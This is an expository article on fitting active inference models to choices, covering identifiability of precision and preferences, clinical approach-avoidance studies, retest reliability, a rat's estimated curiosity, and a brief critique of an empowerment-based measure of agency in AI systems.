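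To see why, let c again be the strength of the preferences, so that a reward is worth +c and an empty arm −c. For each plan, let V be the number of rewards the subject expects minus the number of empty arms, and let I be the information she expects to gain. For two plans a and b of the same length, the normalizing constant of the preferences cancels, and with a fixed γ the choice rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \gamma c\,\big[V(a) - V(b)\big] + \gamma\,\big[I(a) - I(b)\big]$$

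If c doubles and γ halves, their product stays the same, so the goal-seeking term does not change. The information term, however, halves. Two subjects who differ in this way will pursue known rewards identically but explore to different degrees.

Take again the subject who scores one move at a time, with the same chances of a reward as before:

| γ | c | Goes to the cue first | Enters the indicated arm after seeing the cue |
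|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 37% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 31% | 84% |

As in the earlier example, a researcher can estimate only the product γc from the moves after the cue, then divide it by the γ estimated from the opening moves to get c. If the preferences were lopsided, the expected utilities would no longer cancel in the opening moves, but the researcher could calculate their contribution from the later moves and subtract it.

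*Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same balance from the agent's side. An agent with weak preferences puts collecting information ahead of achieving its goals, and one with strong preferences does the reverse. A researcher can therefore use the amount of exploration to infer how strong the preferences are relative to the agent's interest in information. Active inference fixes that interest at one unit of utility per unit of information. If a subject were more curious than that, a researcher using this method would mistake her curiosity for high precision and weak preferences.

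The difference between 37 and 31 percent is small, so over 128 trials the first subject's opening moves will typically be only about three times as likely under her true parameters as under the second subject's. More consistent subjects are easier to separate. One with γ = 4 and c = 4 goes to the cue first on 75 percent of trials, whereas one with γ = 2 and c = 8 does so on 50 percent. But both follow the cue more than 99.9 percent of the time once they have seen it, and a much stronger preference would produce almost the same behavior. The researcher can then estimate γ well but can say only that c isn't small, which is why a good task needs some decisions that the subject doesn't find too easy.

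### What the posterior covariance can show

The fit also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, as a posterior covariance matrix. The diagonal contains the variance of each parameter, and the other entries show whether errors in one estimate are correlated with errors in another. A strong negative correlation between precision and strength of preference means that the data determine their product better than either one. Schwartenbeck and Friston recommend checking this matrix for parameters with similar effects, and changing the task or the model if there are any.

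The researcher's prior can hide the problem, though. The next table shows approximate correlations between the estimates of ln γ and ln c after 128 trials for the subject with γ = 1 and c = 4. The last column shows the correlations if the researcher had kept only the moves the subject made after seeing the cue.

| Variance of the researcher's prior | All moves | Only moves after the cue |
|---|---|---|
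| 1/16 | −0.67 | −0.72 |
| 1/4 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| No prior | −0.90 | −1 |

The moves after the cue cannot separate γ from c because they constrain only the product of the two. Without a prior, the correlation of −1 makes this obvious, but with the tutorial's prior the correlation is −0.72, close to the −0.67 from the full data. The standard deviation of each parameter would also fall from 0.25 in the prior to 0.19, which could be misread as a sign that the data constrain each one separately. Refitting with a wider prior is a simple check, since estimates that depend on the data alone should hardly change.

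Another check uses the software of Nehrer and colleagues, which can draw samples from the posterior instead of approximating it. A researcher can therefore plot the sampled values of γ against those of c and look for a ridge along which one rises as the other falls.

None of these checks can detect an error in a parameter that the researcher held fixed. If A and B are fixed, they have no row in the matrix, and the reported uncertainty is calculated as if they were correct. For example, one subject has γ = 1 and c = 4 but believes that the cue points to the correct side only three times in four. She goes to the cue first on 25 percent of trials, since she expects to learn less from it than from an arm. After seeing the cue, she enters the indicated arm 61 percent of the time.

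A researcher who assumes that the agent trusts the cue completely will see that she hardly explores, and conclude that her precision is very low. But she follows the cue fairly often for somebody who chooses almost at random, so the researcher will also conclude that she wants the reward a great deal. With unlimited trials and both parameters free, the researcher will estimate γ at about 0.09 and c at about 24. This estimate of c is about six times the true value because the researcher has ignored her doubt about the cue.

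The wrong model also fits well. Its predicted choice frequencies are all within three percentage points of the true ones, and 128 trials would typically favor the correct model by a factor of only about 1.5. As the trials accumulated, the posterior covariance would become very small, and the researcher would grow more confident in the wrong answer.

Schwartenbeck and Friston suggest that the tutorial's model may not fit some patients, who may not infer their own precision or may represent losses and wins separately. They propose testing such assumptions by comparing the evidence for different models. This is right in principle, but it helps only if somebody thinks of the correct model and the task is one where the models predict different choices. In the example of the distrusted cue, the researcher would do better to ask the subject how reliable she thinks the cue is, or to vary its reliability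 and watch how her choices change. Estimating her transition model along with her preferences, as some researchers do for drivers, would not help, because her mistake is in A.

*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) explicitly separates belief parameters from value parameters. In its model, an agent switches between bundles of preferences, habits and precision according to the situation it thinks it is in, while A, B and D stay the same. Poschl tests the model on a task in which the better option changes without warning, and reports consistent parameter recovery. He also centers the log preferences on zero, which fixes the constant that cannot be inferred from choices. But he calls the separation "somewhat artificial" and says other assignments are possible.

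### Phenotyping agency in AI systems

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using computational phenotyping to measure agency in AI systems, whether or not the systems are built on active inference. They define agency by three criteria: the system acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can explain the actions by tracing them to those internal states. They demonstrate the method on a simplified T-maze.

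One arm of this maze holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and an agent that enters either arm stays there. The agent can go left, go right or visit the cue. Visiting the cue provides one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so an active inference agent goes there first even though it plans only one move ahead.

The measure that Wilson and colleagues compute is empowerment, which describes how much control an agent has over what it will observe next:

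$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O')$$

A is the agent's action and O′ is the next observation. I(A; O′) is their mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. If each of n actions leads with certainty to a different observation, the empowerment is log₂ n.

| Situation | Actions the agent can tell apart by their results | Empowerment | Label |
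|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Two: visit the cue or enter an arm | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In an arm | One: nothing it does changes what it observes | 0 bits | Low agency |
| After seeing the cue | Three: cheese, shock or the cue again | 1.585 bits | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as one action because each gives even odds of cheese or shock. After the cue, the agent knows which arm holds the cheese, so each action has a different result. Wilson and colleagues conclude that exploring increases an agent's empowerment. They also conclude that governance can use physical constraints to control agents with no empowerment, but has to work increasingly through agents' preferences as empowerment rises.

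The calculation is sound, but it doesn't yet phenotype anything in the psychiatric sense. A phenotype is supposed to distinguish one agent from another, and the three labels describe the same agent in three situations. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand to the true probabilities, fitted no parameters to observed choices and tested no deployed AI system.

These values also don't depend on preferences, because the definition allows the agent to choose its actions in any way. An agent that sought shocks would have the same empowerment in all three situations. Wilson and colleagues consider a version that takes preferences into account, but an agent that loves cheese would then always score zero, since it always makes the same choice. It is hard to see how a measure that ignores preferences could show when controlling an agent through its preferences would work.

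The result also depends on how the researcher describes the observations. Wilson and colleagues point out that in the T-maze in pymdp, a Python package for active inference, the agent also observes its location. Left and right then look different from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. They suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. Empowerment would then depend on preferences again, but a researcher would have to know those preferences first.

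For a system with an explicit generative model, a researcher can read off the beliefs needed for the calculation. For any other system, the researcher has to infer them from behavior or assume them. An agent that did not trust the cue at all would still have only 1 bit of empowerment after visiting it, because left and right would still look the same to it. A researcher who assumed that the agent trusted the cue would report 1.585 bits.

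## Volunteers and patients: fitted preferences in real choice tasks

Researchers can compare an estimate with a simulated subject's true parameters, but with real people they need other checks, such as what participants say about themselves or whether the estimates are similar a year later. Researchers also can't set a volunteer's beliefs, so most display the odds and assume that participants believe them.

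### Snacks and colors

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues asked 20 hungry volunteers to choose between pairs of snack lotteries. Each lottery showed one or more snacks, all equally likely to be the prize. At the end, each volunteer received one of their choices, picked at random. The researchers left out snacks that people strongly liked or disliked, so that half the trials could offer options with similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

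Expected utility theory predicts that these choices will be close to 50-50. The risk term in expected free energy also rewards the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is ln n for n equally likely snacks. If someone likes four snacks equally and has a precision of 1, active inference therefore predicts that 80 percent of the time they will choose a lottery over all four rather than a guaranteed one of them.

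The researchers first predicted each choice from the volunteers' ratings of the snacks. Expected utility and entropy both helped explain the choices, even after accounting for risk in the economist's sense (the variance of the utilities). The model with entropy had a 0.99 probability of describing more of the population than its rival (its exceedance probability).

They then ignored the ratings and estimated each volunteer's snack preferences and prior precision from the choices alone, with and without the entropy term. The model with entropy and an individual precision for each volunteer again performed best. On trials where this model clearly favored one option and expected utility did not, 75 percent of choices were for that option. The estimated preferences correlated with the ratings at 0.90. Volunteers gave the ratings after making their choices, so the choices may have influenced the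 ratings, but the comparison is still a useful check that no simulation can provide.

In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colors, knowing only that a square in one of the chosen colors would then appear on the screen. They tended to choose the set with more colors, although there was nothing to win.

It is less clear why people preferred these options. All the outcomes in an option were equally likely, so entropy always rose with the number of items, and someone who likes longer lists would make the same choices. Unequal odds would separate the two explanations. A lottery with a 97 percent chance of one snack and a 1 percent chance of each of three others lists the same number of snacks as an even lottery over four, but its entropy is 0.17 instead of 1.39.

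The result also depends on how Schwartenbeck and colleagues represent the draw. They treat the snack a person gets as a state that the lottery reaches at random, which puts the randomness in the transition model. If they had put it in the observation mapping, A, the ambiguity would have cancelled the entropy, as it did for the arm that paid out like a roulette wheel, and active inference would have predicted the same choices as expected utility. The experiment is good evidence that people like having more possible outcomes, but weaker evidence for active inference, which could have accommodated the opposite result.

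### Waiting for a better offer

*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015), a paper on addiction, describes a gambling game in which a player starts with an offer of 9 to 35 pence. The player can accept it or wait for an offer of 80 pence, at the risk of losing the first offer and winning nothing. A round lasts four or eight steps. With each step the high offer becomes less likely to arrive and the low offer more likely to disappear.

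The researchers had used this game in an earlier brain-imaging experiment and estimated three parameters for each player: prior precision, sensitivity to differences between the payoffs, and the expected hazard rate, which describes how the chances change as the player waits. Players with a higher prior precision accepted the first offer less often and waited longer. Changes in estimated precision during the game were associated with activity in midbrain regions that use dopamine.

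Estimating the hazard rate allows for players being wrong about the odds, whereas the model of the snack lotteries takes the odds as given. But a player may wait because they expect the high offer to arrive or because they care a lot about getting it. Suppose, in a simplified version, that a player has a single chance to wait, after which they get either 80 pence or nothing. The player follows expected utility and is indifferent between waiting and accepting 20 pence. If they value money at its face value, they must think the chance of the high offer is one in four. If its value to them grows with the square root of the amount, they must think the chance is one in two. A researcher therefore has to know how the player values money to infer their belief from the choice, and a mistake about that value will produce a mistake about the belief.

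The researchers simulated the addictive behavior in the paper by changing the model's prior beliefs and observing how it played, which gives predictions about patients but no estimates from them. They argue that patients may draw correct inferences from an unusual model of the world, and that measuring how far someone falls short of perfect play would not reveal this. For example, they suggest that in addiction, overly habitual behavior may come from low confidence, while in obsessive-compulsive disorder it may come from high anxiety. Two such patients might play equally badly and be distinguishable only by their parameters.

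### Unpleasant pictures and points

The largest clinical studies use a task in which people weigh earning points against seeing unpleasant pictures. Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2020) tested 478 people in Tulsa, Oklahoma, for the original study, *Greater decision uncertainty characterizes a transdiagnostic patient sample during approach-avoidance conflict*. Of these, 260 had depression or anxiety disorders, 159 had substance use disorders (many with depression or anxiety as well), and 59 were healthy.

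Participants move a figure to one of nine positions on a runway. A sun at one end stands for a pleasant picture and sound, and a cloud at the other stands for an unpleasant pair, such as a scene of violence with screaming. The position sets the odds, from a 10 percent chance of the cloud's outcome at the far end to 90 percent next to it. Bars show how many points come with each outcome. There are 60 trials, 12 of each type:

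- In three types of conflict trial, the unpleasant outcome brings 2, 4 or 6 points and the pleasant one brings none.
- In avoidance trials neither outcome brings points, so the only reason to move is to avoid the picture.
- In reward trials both outcomes are pleasant and one of them brings 2 points.

The points are not worth any money.

The model has two free parameters. Emotional conflict (EC) is how much the participant dislikes the unpleasant outcome, measured in points. In C, the pleasant picture has a value of 0, each point adds 1, and the unpleasant picture subtracts EC, so a person with an EC of 4 needs at least four points to make up for the unpleasant picture. Decision uncertainty (DU) is the hyperprior β from the simulated maze, so a higher DU means less consistent choices.

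Since participants know their position and the type of trial, they have no hidden state to learn about. The randomness is in A, which leaves only the expected log preference. If r points come with the unpleasant outcome and a position gives it a probability p, the position is worth p(r − EC). For positions 1 and 2, the choice rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{position 1})}{P(\text{position 2})} = \kappa\,(p_1 - p_2)(r - EC)$$

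where κ is the participant's overall consistency, which is inversely proportional to DU. In the reward trials, r − EC becomes 2, so these trials reveal κ whatever the participant thinks of the pictures. The conflict and avoidance trials then reveal EC.

Smith and colleagues also tried a third parameter for the value of a point, but found in simulations that they couldn't recover it. This is because, in the formula, caring half as much about both points and pictures has exactly the same effect as halving κ, and the runway, unlike the T-maze, offers no exploration that could separate the two. Fixing the value of a point at 1 makes the estimates unique, but DU then includes indifference to the whole task. A simpler model without DU fitted the choices worse.

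The results surprised the researchers. Avoidance is a familiar problem in anxiety and depression, yet patients tended to avoid the pictures less than healthy participants did. In the follow-up study, Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, tested 325 of the same people again a year later. The average estimates on the two occasions were:

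| Group | EC at first test | EC a year later | DU at first test | DU a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (49) | 3.28 | 4.47 | 2.80 | 2.33 |
| Depression or anxiety (192) | 3.08 | 3.30 | 4.71 | 3.46 |
| Substance use (84) | 2.06 | 1.99 | 5.01 | 4.60 |

The individual values vary widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. In groups matched for age and reading ability, both patient groups had a lower EC than the healthy group, and the substance use group had a higher DU. At the follow-up, participants chose the position the model considered most probable on 81 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent by chance.

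*Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict* (Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered retest in a second sample from the same project, with 480 people at the start and 287 a year later. EC was again lower in both patient groups, and again mainly among women. DU was higher in the substance use group than in the depression and anxiety group, but its difference from the healthy group did not replicate.

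### Dislike, or a different belief?

The model assumes that every participant believes the displayed odds. For the trials with two points, Smith, Lavalley and Taylor (2023), in *Elevated decision uncertainty and reduced avoidance drives*, set the probability of the unpleasant outcome to run from 0.1 to 0.9 along the runway, as shown to participants. Because the task shows the odds, participants don't have to guess what a position means. But they may not believe the odds, and the odds don't describe everything that matters to them.

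Suppose a participant suspects that the position matters less than the experimenters claim, and treats the range from 10 to 90 percent as if it ran from 30 to 70. This halves every difference in probability, which has the same effect as halving κ. With enough trials, the researcher will estimate a DU twice as high as it should be. In the table above, the substance use group starts with an average DU about 1.8 times that of the healthy group, so a difference in trust of this size would be enough to produce the gap.

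EC has a different problem. The display gives the probability of an unpleasant picture, but not how unpleasant it will be. One participant may strongly dislike the worst pictures but expect only half of the unpleasant ones to bother her. Another may dislike the worst pictures half as much but expect every unpleasant picture to be that bad. They will make the same choices on every trial, because only the expected unpleasantness enters the formula.

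| Participant | Fitted EC | Fitted DU |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the odds, dislikes the pictures by 2 points, true DU of 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, but thinks the position matters half as much | 2 | 6 |
| The same, but cares half as much about both points and pictures | 2 | 6 |
| The same, but chooses half as consistently | 2 | 6 |
| The same as the first, but dislikes the pictures by 4 points and expects half of them to be harmless | 2 | 3 |

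A low EC could therefore mean that a participant minds the pictures less or expects milder ones. Experience might correct that expectation over 60 trials, but the model doesn't include learning, so any resulting change in the participant's choices would appear as inconsistency.

The model also leaves out any preference for compromise. The value p(r − EC) changes steadily along the runway, so the best position is always at one end (or all nine are equally good, if r equals EC). Somebody who stands in the middle on every trial is consistent, but the model can fit this behavior only with a very high DU. Smith and colleagues mention that patients may have stayed near the middle because they were unsure how to respond. DU would then measure uncertainty, as its name suggests, but if the patients stayed there because they wanted a compromise, it would measure that preference instead.

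The questionnaires that participants completed after the task help a little. At the one-year test, EC correlated at 0.75 with agreement that "I always tried to move all the way away" from the unpleasant outcome, and DU correlated at 0.44 with reported difficulty in deciding. The quoted statement, however, nearly describes the behavior that the researchers used to estimate EC. People with a high EC also found the pictures more upsetting, which is better evidence, but the correlation was only 0.30, so most of the variation in EC has some other source (or the one-question measure is very noisy).

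Mehta and colleagues list several explanations for patients' low EC. Patients may react less to unpleasant things, or already feel bad enough that a picture makes little difference. They may hate missing out on points. They may also trust their own feelings less, or collect points because they believe the experimenters expect it. Some of these explanations involve preferences and others involve beliefs, and the researchers conclude that separating them will require a better task.

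The researchers could improve the task by showing the picture before the participant moves. A participant who had expected half the pictures to be harmless would then accept an upsetting one only for more than four points, while one who had expected them all to be equally bad would still accept it for slightly more than two. For DU, the researchers could ask participants how likely they think each outcome is at each position.

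A different parameterization can also change how a patient's behavior is interpreted. *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* uses a model with separate weights for reward and aversion, and links depression to reduced sensitivity to reward. In the runway model, halving the weight on reward while leaving aversion unchanged would double both EC and DU. A researcher might then describe the patient as more troubled by the pictures and less sure what to do, although only the patient's interest in points had changed.

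### Paying a ranger for information

The runway task leaves nothing to explore. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a task in which exploring is useful. They recorded electrical brain activity from the scalp (EEG) while 25 people made 120 rounds of choices.

Participants collect apples, which they later exchange for money. They choose between a safe path, which always yields 6 apples, and a risky path, which yields between 0 and 12, with an average of 9.6 in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one. The context changes at random from round to round, and on some rounds participants can pay a ranger one apple to tell them the current context. They know that there are two contexts but have to learn by experience how many apples the risky path tends to yield in each.

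The researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Novelty is uncertainty about the risky path's rewards in each context, and it falls as a participant tries the path. Variability includes uncertainty about the current context, which returns every round and can be resolved by the ranger. Their active inference model has separate weights for reducing novelty, reducing variability and gaining reward. Its other free parameters are a learning rate and a prior. Different actions reduce the two kinds of uncertainty, which also change differently over time, so in principle the researchers can estimate their weights separately from participants' choices.

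The separate weights also remove the fixed relative weighting of information and utility that made it possible to distinguish precision from strength of preference in the T-maze. Doubling all three weights would therefore produce the same behavior as doubling precision, which is not a free parameter here. Only the ratios between the weights describe what a participant cares about.

The active inference model fitted the choices better than two reinforcement learning models under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for each extra parameter. The first reinforcement learning model learned the value of each action directly from rewards, and the second learned how the environment works and used that knowledge to choose. Both had a learning rate and a temperature as free parameters, and the second also had a prior. Neither had a parameter for interest in information.

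The comparison therefore supports adding such an interest to a basic learning model, but it doesn't show that expected free energy is the right way to add it. A reinforcement learning model with a bonus for unfamiliar options might have done as well. Participants' readiness to ask the ranger is also weaker evidence of curiosity than it looks, because someone who knew the averages and wanted only apples would pay to ask too. They could expect 6.8 apples after paying and taking the better path, compared with 6 without asking.

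Choices in the bad context are more informative, because taking the risky path there loses apples on average. Participants tried it early on, then mostly switched to the safe path but occasionally went back. The model does not predict these late switches back. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants had forgotten what the risky path yielded and wanted to check, which would be a change in belief. A renewed interest in exploring could produce the same choices, but a model with constant weights on information cannot represent that change.

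The EEG recordings linked novelty to activity over frontal, central and parietal regions, and variability to activity over frontal and central regions. This suggests that the brain processes the two differently, but it doesn't show how much each one affects a participant's choices, which the weights are meant to measure.

### The same people, tested again

If EC and DU describe lasting features of a person, their estimates should be similar when the person repeats the task. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is roughly the share of the variation in estimates that comes from stable differences between people. These researchers call an ICC above 0.4 fair and above 0.6 good. Their version of the ICC is unaffected by any change that everybody shares.

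| Study | People | Interval | EC | DU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2021 | 30 healthy | 2–3 weeks | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2021 | 325, mostly patients | 1 year | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Mehta and colleagues, 2025 | 287, mostly patients | 1 year | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Mehta and colleagues place these figures near the middle of the range for computational measures from other tasks, which runs from poor to excellent, even though the retests of those measures came after much shorter intervals. The raw behavior was no more stable in the 2025 retest, with an ICC of 0.54 to 0.71 for the average runway position, depending on the type of trial, and 0.37 to 0.51 for the variability of choices.

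A low ICC may only mean that the estimates are noisy, because 60 trials are not many. The recovery test indicates how much noise to expect. Smith and colleagues simulated 46 combinations of parameters found in their participants, and the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.94 for DU and 0.90 for EC. If a parameter stays the same, two independent estimates of it should then correlate at about the square of these figures, or 0.88 for DU and 0.81 for EC.

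Over two to three weeks, EC was about as stable as this calculation allows, but DU was much less stable, at 0.54. Smith and colleagues suggest that the cause is measurement error, perhaps combined with growing familiarity with the task. But the simulations, which include the error from having only 60 trials, predict a much higher figure. So either DU changes within weeks, or people choose in ways that the model doesn't describe, such as compromising on one occasion and committing on the next. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 people. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.75.

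Estimates can also differ because the person has changed. The ICC for EC fell from 0.84 after a few weeks to 0.52 after a year, as we would expect if people's attitudes drift, and Smith and colleagues interpret it that way. But the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the short interval involved healthy volunteers and the long one mostly patients, and an ICC depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person changes. The ICCs from the two one-year retests, 0.52 and 0.70, also differ by more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

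The evidence of real change would be better if the parameters changed along with something else. DU fell in all three groups in both samples, most plausibly because people had done the task before. But in the first sample, changes in the two parameters were unrelated to changes in symptoms. The depression and anxiety group's average depression score fell from 12.6 to 8.3 over the year, while its EC barely changed. An apparent link between EC and a later increase in behavioral inhibition, a tendency to hold back from possible threats, did not replicate in 2025. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the parameters may reflect traits that persist when a patient feels better.

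A parameter can also be stable but mislabeled. Someone who always doubts that the runway position matters will get a high DU every time, and someone who always expects mild pictures will get a low EC. Retesting can't reveal either mistake, even with more trials to raise the ICC, because a lasting belief produces estimates as steady as those from a lasting preference.

A mislabeled parameter can be just as useful as a correctly labeled one for classifying patients, since classification requires only a number that differs between the groups. Mehta and colleagues trained a program to distinguish patients who had only affective disorders from those who had only substance use disorders. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for the two groups, was 0.71 with EC, DU, age and sex, compared with 0.47 with age and sex alone. The label matters more for treatment. If patients approach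 the pictures because they expect them to be mild, a therapist might try to change that expectation, but this would do little for patients who expect very unpleasant pictures and don't mind them.

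## A rat choosing between two options: estimating curiosity trial by trial

In *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, Konaka and Naoki (2023) estimate an animal's curiosity, or interest in information, separately for each choice so that they can track how it rises and falls during an experiment. They apply their method, iFEP (inverse free energy principle), to a rat that chose repeatedly between left and right. Each option gave a reward with some probability, and these probabilities occasionally changed without warning.

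### What the model rat believes and wants

The model rat doesn't know the reward probabilities and assumes that they drift. For each option it keeps a belief about a hidden number w, which the function f(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) converts into a reward probability, so that w = 0 means 50 percent. The belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. The rat assumes that w takes a random step with variance σ_w² on every trial, so its uncertainty about both options grows from v to K = v + σ_w² before it sees the next outcome. If it chooses an option and the outcome is o (1 for a reward, 0 for none), it updates its belief about that option:

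$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \alpha K\,[\,o - f(\mu)\,], \qquad \frac{1}{v_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{K} + f(\mu_{\text{new}})\,[1 - f(\mu_{\text{new}})]$$

Here α is a learning rate. For the option the rat chose, the mean moves toward the outcome, by more if the rat was unsure, and the variance shrinks. For the option it did not choose, the mean stays the same and the variance becomes K, so the rat grows less certain about that option.

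The rat then scores each option:

$$U_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + c_t\,\mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}]$$

The rat usually expects to learn more about w from an option it has neglected. The weight c_t is the rat's curiosity on trial t. In standard active inference it is always 1, but here it can take any value, including a negative one. The choice rule is the same softmax as in the maze, except that higher scores are better and the precision is called β.

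Konaka and Naoki simulated some extreme cases. When one option always gave a reward and the other did so half the time, an agent with high curiosity (c = 10) and no desire for rewards preferred the second, because it could learn nothing from a guaranteed reward. An agent with c = −10 stuck to whichever option it tried first. When the left option never gave a reward and the right did so half the time, agents with c = −10 settled on the left in 505 of 1,000 runs.

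### Working back to curiosity

The researcher sees only the choices and the rewards, and has to infer five hidden quantities on each trial: the curiosity, and the mean and variance of the rat's belief about each option. The beliefs leave little to infer. Once the researcher has fixed α, σ_w² and the rat's initial beliefs, the learning rule computes all later beliefs from the record of choices and rewards. Curiosity is the only quantity with random variation of its own. Konaka and Naoki assume that it follows a random walk,

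$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \epsilon\,\zeta_t$$

where ζ_t is standard normal noise and ε sets the size of the steps. They estimate it with a particle filter, which keeps a large population of guesses, followed by a backward pass:

1. Create 100,000 guesses, or particles, each with its own curiosity, beliefs and values of α, β and σ_w².
2. On each trial, change every particle's curiosity by a random amount and update its beliefs with the learning rule.
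3. Favor the particles that gave a high probability to the rat's actual choice, and discard those that gave it a low one.
4. After the last trial, go back through the record and revise each estimate in light of the later choices. This step, a Kalman smoother, treats the cloud of particles as a normal distribution and the learning rule as approximately linear.

Each particle keeps the values of α, β and σ_w² it started with, and the values in the surviving particles are the estimates. Reward size affects choices only when multiplied by β, so the two cannot be separated, much as preference strength and precision could not be separated in the maze after the cue. Konaka and Naoki therefore set reward size to 1, which makes curiosity a weight relative to reward. They also set ε to 1 and restricted α to between 0.04 and 0.06 because these settings worked best on simulated data.

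In their tests, the method recovered the changing curiosity and beliefs of a simulated agent, and the results depended little on ε. Li and Wang (2025), in *Balancing Exploration and Cybersickness*, ran a similar test over 1,000 trials in which curiosity rose and fell in waves between −4 and 4. Their estimates followed these changes and improved with longer runs. But as with the simulated maze, the agents learned by the same rule that the researchers assumed when fitting them.

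### A rat that avoids the unknown

The rat's choices came from a public dataset that Ito and Doya collected for *Validation of Decision-Making Models and Analysis of Decision Variables* (2009). Konaka and Naoki analyzed 390 choices by one rat and estimated α at 0.058, β at 6.99 and σ_w² at 0.56. With as much drift as that σ_w² implies, the rat would think that an option that now pays half the time could easily pay 10 or 90 percent of the time ten trials later.

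The estimated curiosity was negative on almost every trial. It was −1.1 or lower for 110 choices, between −1.1 and −0.7 for 93, and above −0.7 for the other 187. A curiosity of −1 means that the rat dislikes 0.1 units of extra information as much as a ten-percentage-point drop in its chance of a reward. (Information is measured using natural logarithms, so a yes-or-no outcome can provide at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units.) Konaka and Naoki find negative curiosity reasonable for a hungry animal, which would want to be confident of getting food.

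To check that the method doesn't produce negative values by itself, they simulated 1,000 agents with no curiosity in the same experiment and estimated each agent's curiosity. The rat's average was lower than almost all of theirs (P < 0.01), so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the rat learns the way the model assumes.

Curiosity also rose when the reward probabilities suddenly changed. Its level was unrelated to how much information the two options offered in total, but its rate of change was strongly correlated with that total. Konaka and Naoki suggest that the rat raises its curiosity when it becomes less sure of the reward probabilities.

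### When a wrong belief looks like curiosity

Suppose that a rat has no curiosity at all, but learns by a different rule from the one the researcher assumes. Let ΔR* be the difference in expected reward between left and right according to the rat's own beliefs, and ΔR the difference according to the researcher's rule. Let ΔI be the difference in information gain according to that rule. The rat's choices depend on ΔR*, while the model's depend on ΔR + cΔI. The model therefore matches the rat exactly if

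$$c = \frac{\Delta R^* - \Delta R}{\Delta I}$$

Any error in the beliefs we attribute to the rat appears as curiosity. Because c can change from trial to trial, some sequence of values will reproduce any given choice probabilities, as long as the two options never offer equal information. The random walk makes sudden jumps in c less probable but does little to exclude errors that build up gradually, as errors about beliefs often do.

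For example, suppose that a rat has chosen left for some time and has ignored the right for the last ten trials. Both options pay half the time. An uncertainty-averse rat with a curiosity of −1 still expects each option to pay half the time, but has become unsure about the right. A pessimistic rat has no curiosity, and its estimate of an option falls by 4 percent of its value on every trial that it ignores it. *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats* uses a forgetting rule of this kind. With the β and σ_w² of the real rat, the scores are:

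| | Uncertainty-averse rat | Pessimistic rat |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected reward, right | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Information gain, left | 0.14 | has no effect |
| Information gain, right | 0.31 | has no effect |
| Curiosity | −1 | 0 |
| Score, left | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Score, right | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Chooses left | 76% | 76% |

If neither rat chose the right option for another ten trials, the uncertainty-averse rat would then choose left 84 percent of the time and the pessimistic rat 88 percent. More such data would not help much, because the method would estimate that the pessimistic rat's curiosity had drifted from −1 to −1.2. Konaka and Naoki suggest that their method could help diagnose mental disorders, and that social withdrawal would appear as negative curiosity. But a patient who stays home because they believe the outside world has become worse could produce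 the same estimate.

The experimenter could tell the two rats apart by changing what a choice can teach them without first changing what they expect. The rats could be trained that when a light is on, they will see whether each option would have given food, whichever they choose. After ten ordinary trials on the left, the light comes on. The uncertainty-averse rat will learn the same amount either way, so it should now choose left only half the time. The pessimistic rat still expects less from the right and should choose left 76 percent of the time. The light would have to come on rarely, since each such trial also corrects the pessimistic rat's belief, and the test works only if rats can learn from food that they see but don't get. Making the rats visit the right instead wouldn't separate them. They would find that it still gives food half the time, which would remove one rat's uncertainty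 and the other's pessimism and make both indifferent.

The information gains in the table are exact. Konaka and Naoki use an approximation that is accurate only when the rat is fairly sure of its beliefs. For the neglected option in the example, their formula gives an information gain of 0.93, which is more than a yes-or-no outcome can provide. With that formula, a curiosity of only about −0.24 would produce the 76 percent. The sign is the same in this case, but the estimated size of a rat's curiosity may depend heavily on the approximation.

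### Other learning rules

Funamizu, Ito and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, found the opposite sign in a similar task. Five rats poked their noses into a left or right hole for food pellets across 130 sessions. The model included a weight on how uncertain the rat was about each hole. Its median estimate was 3.47, which means the rats sought out uncertainty. Adding the weight improved predictions of sessions not used for fitting, although the improvement was only just significant (P = 0.03).

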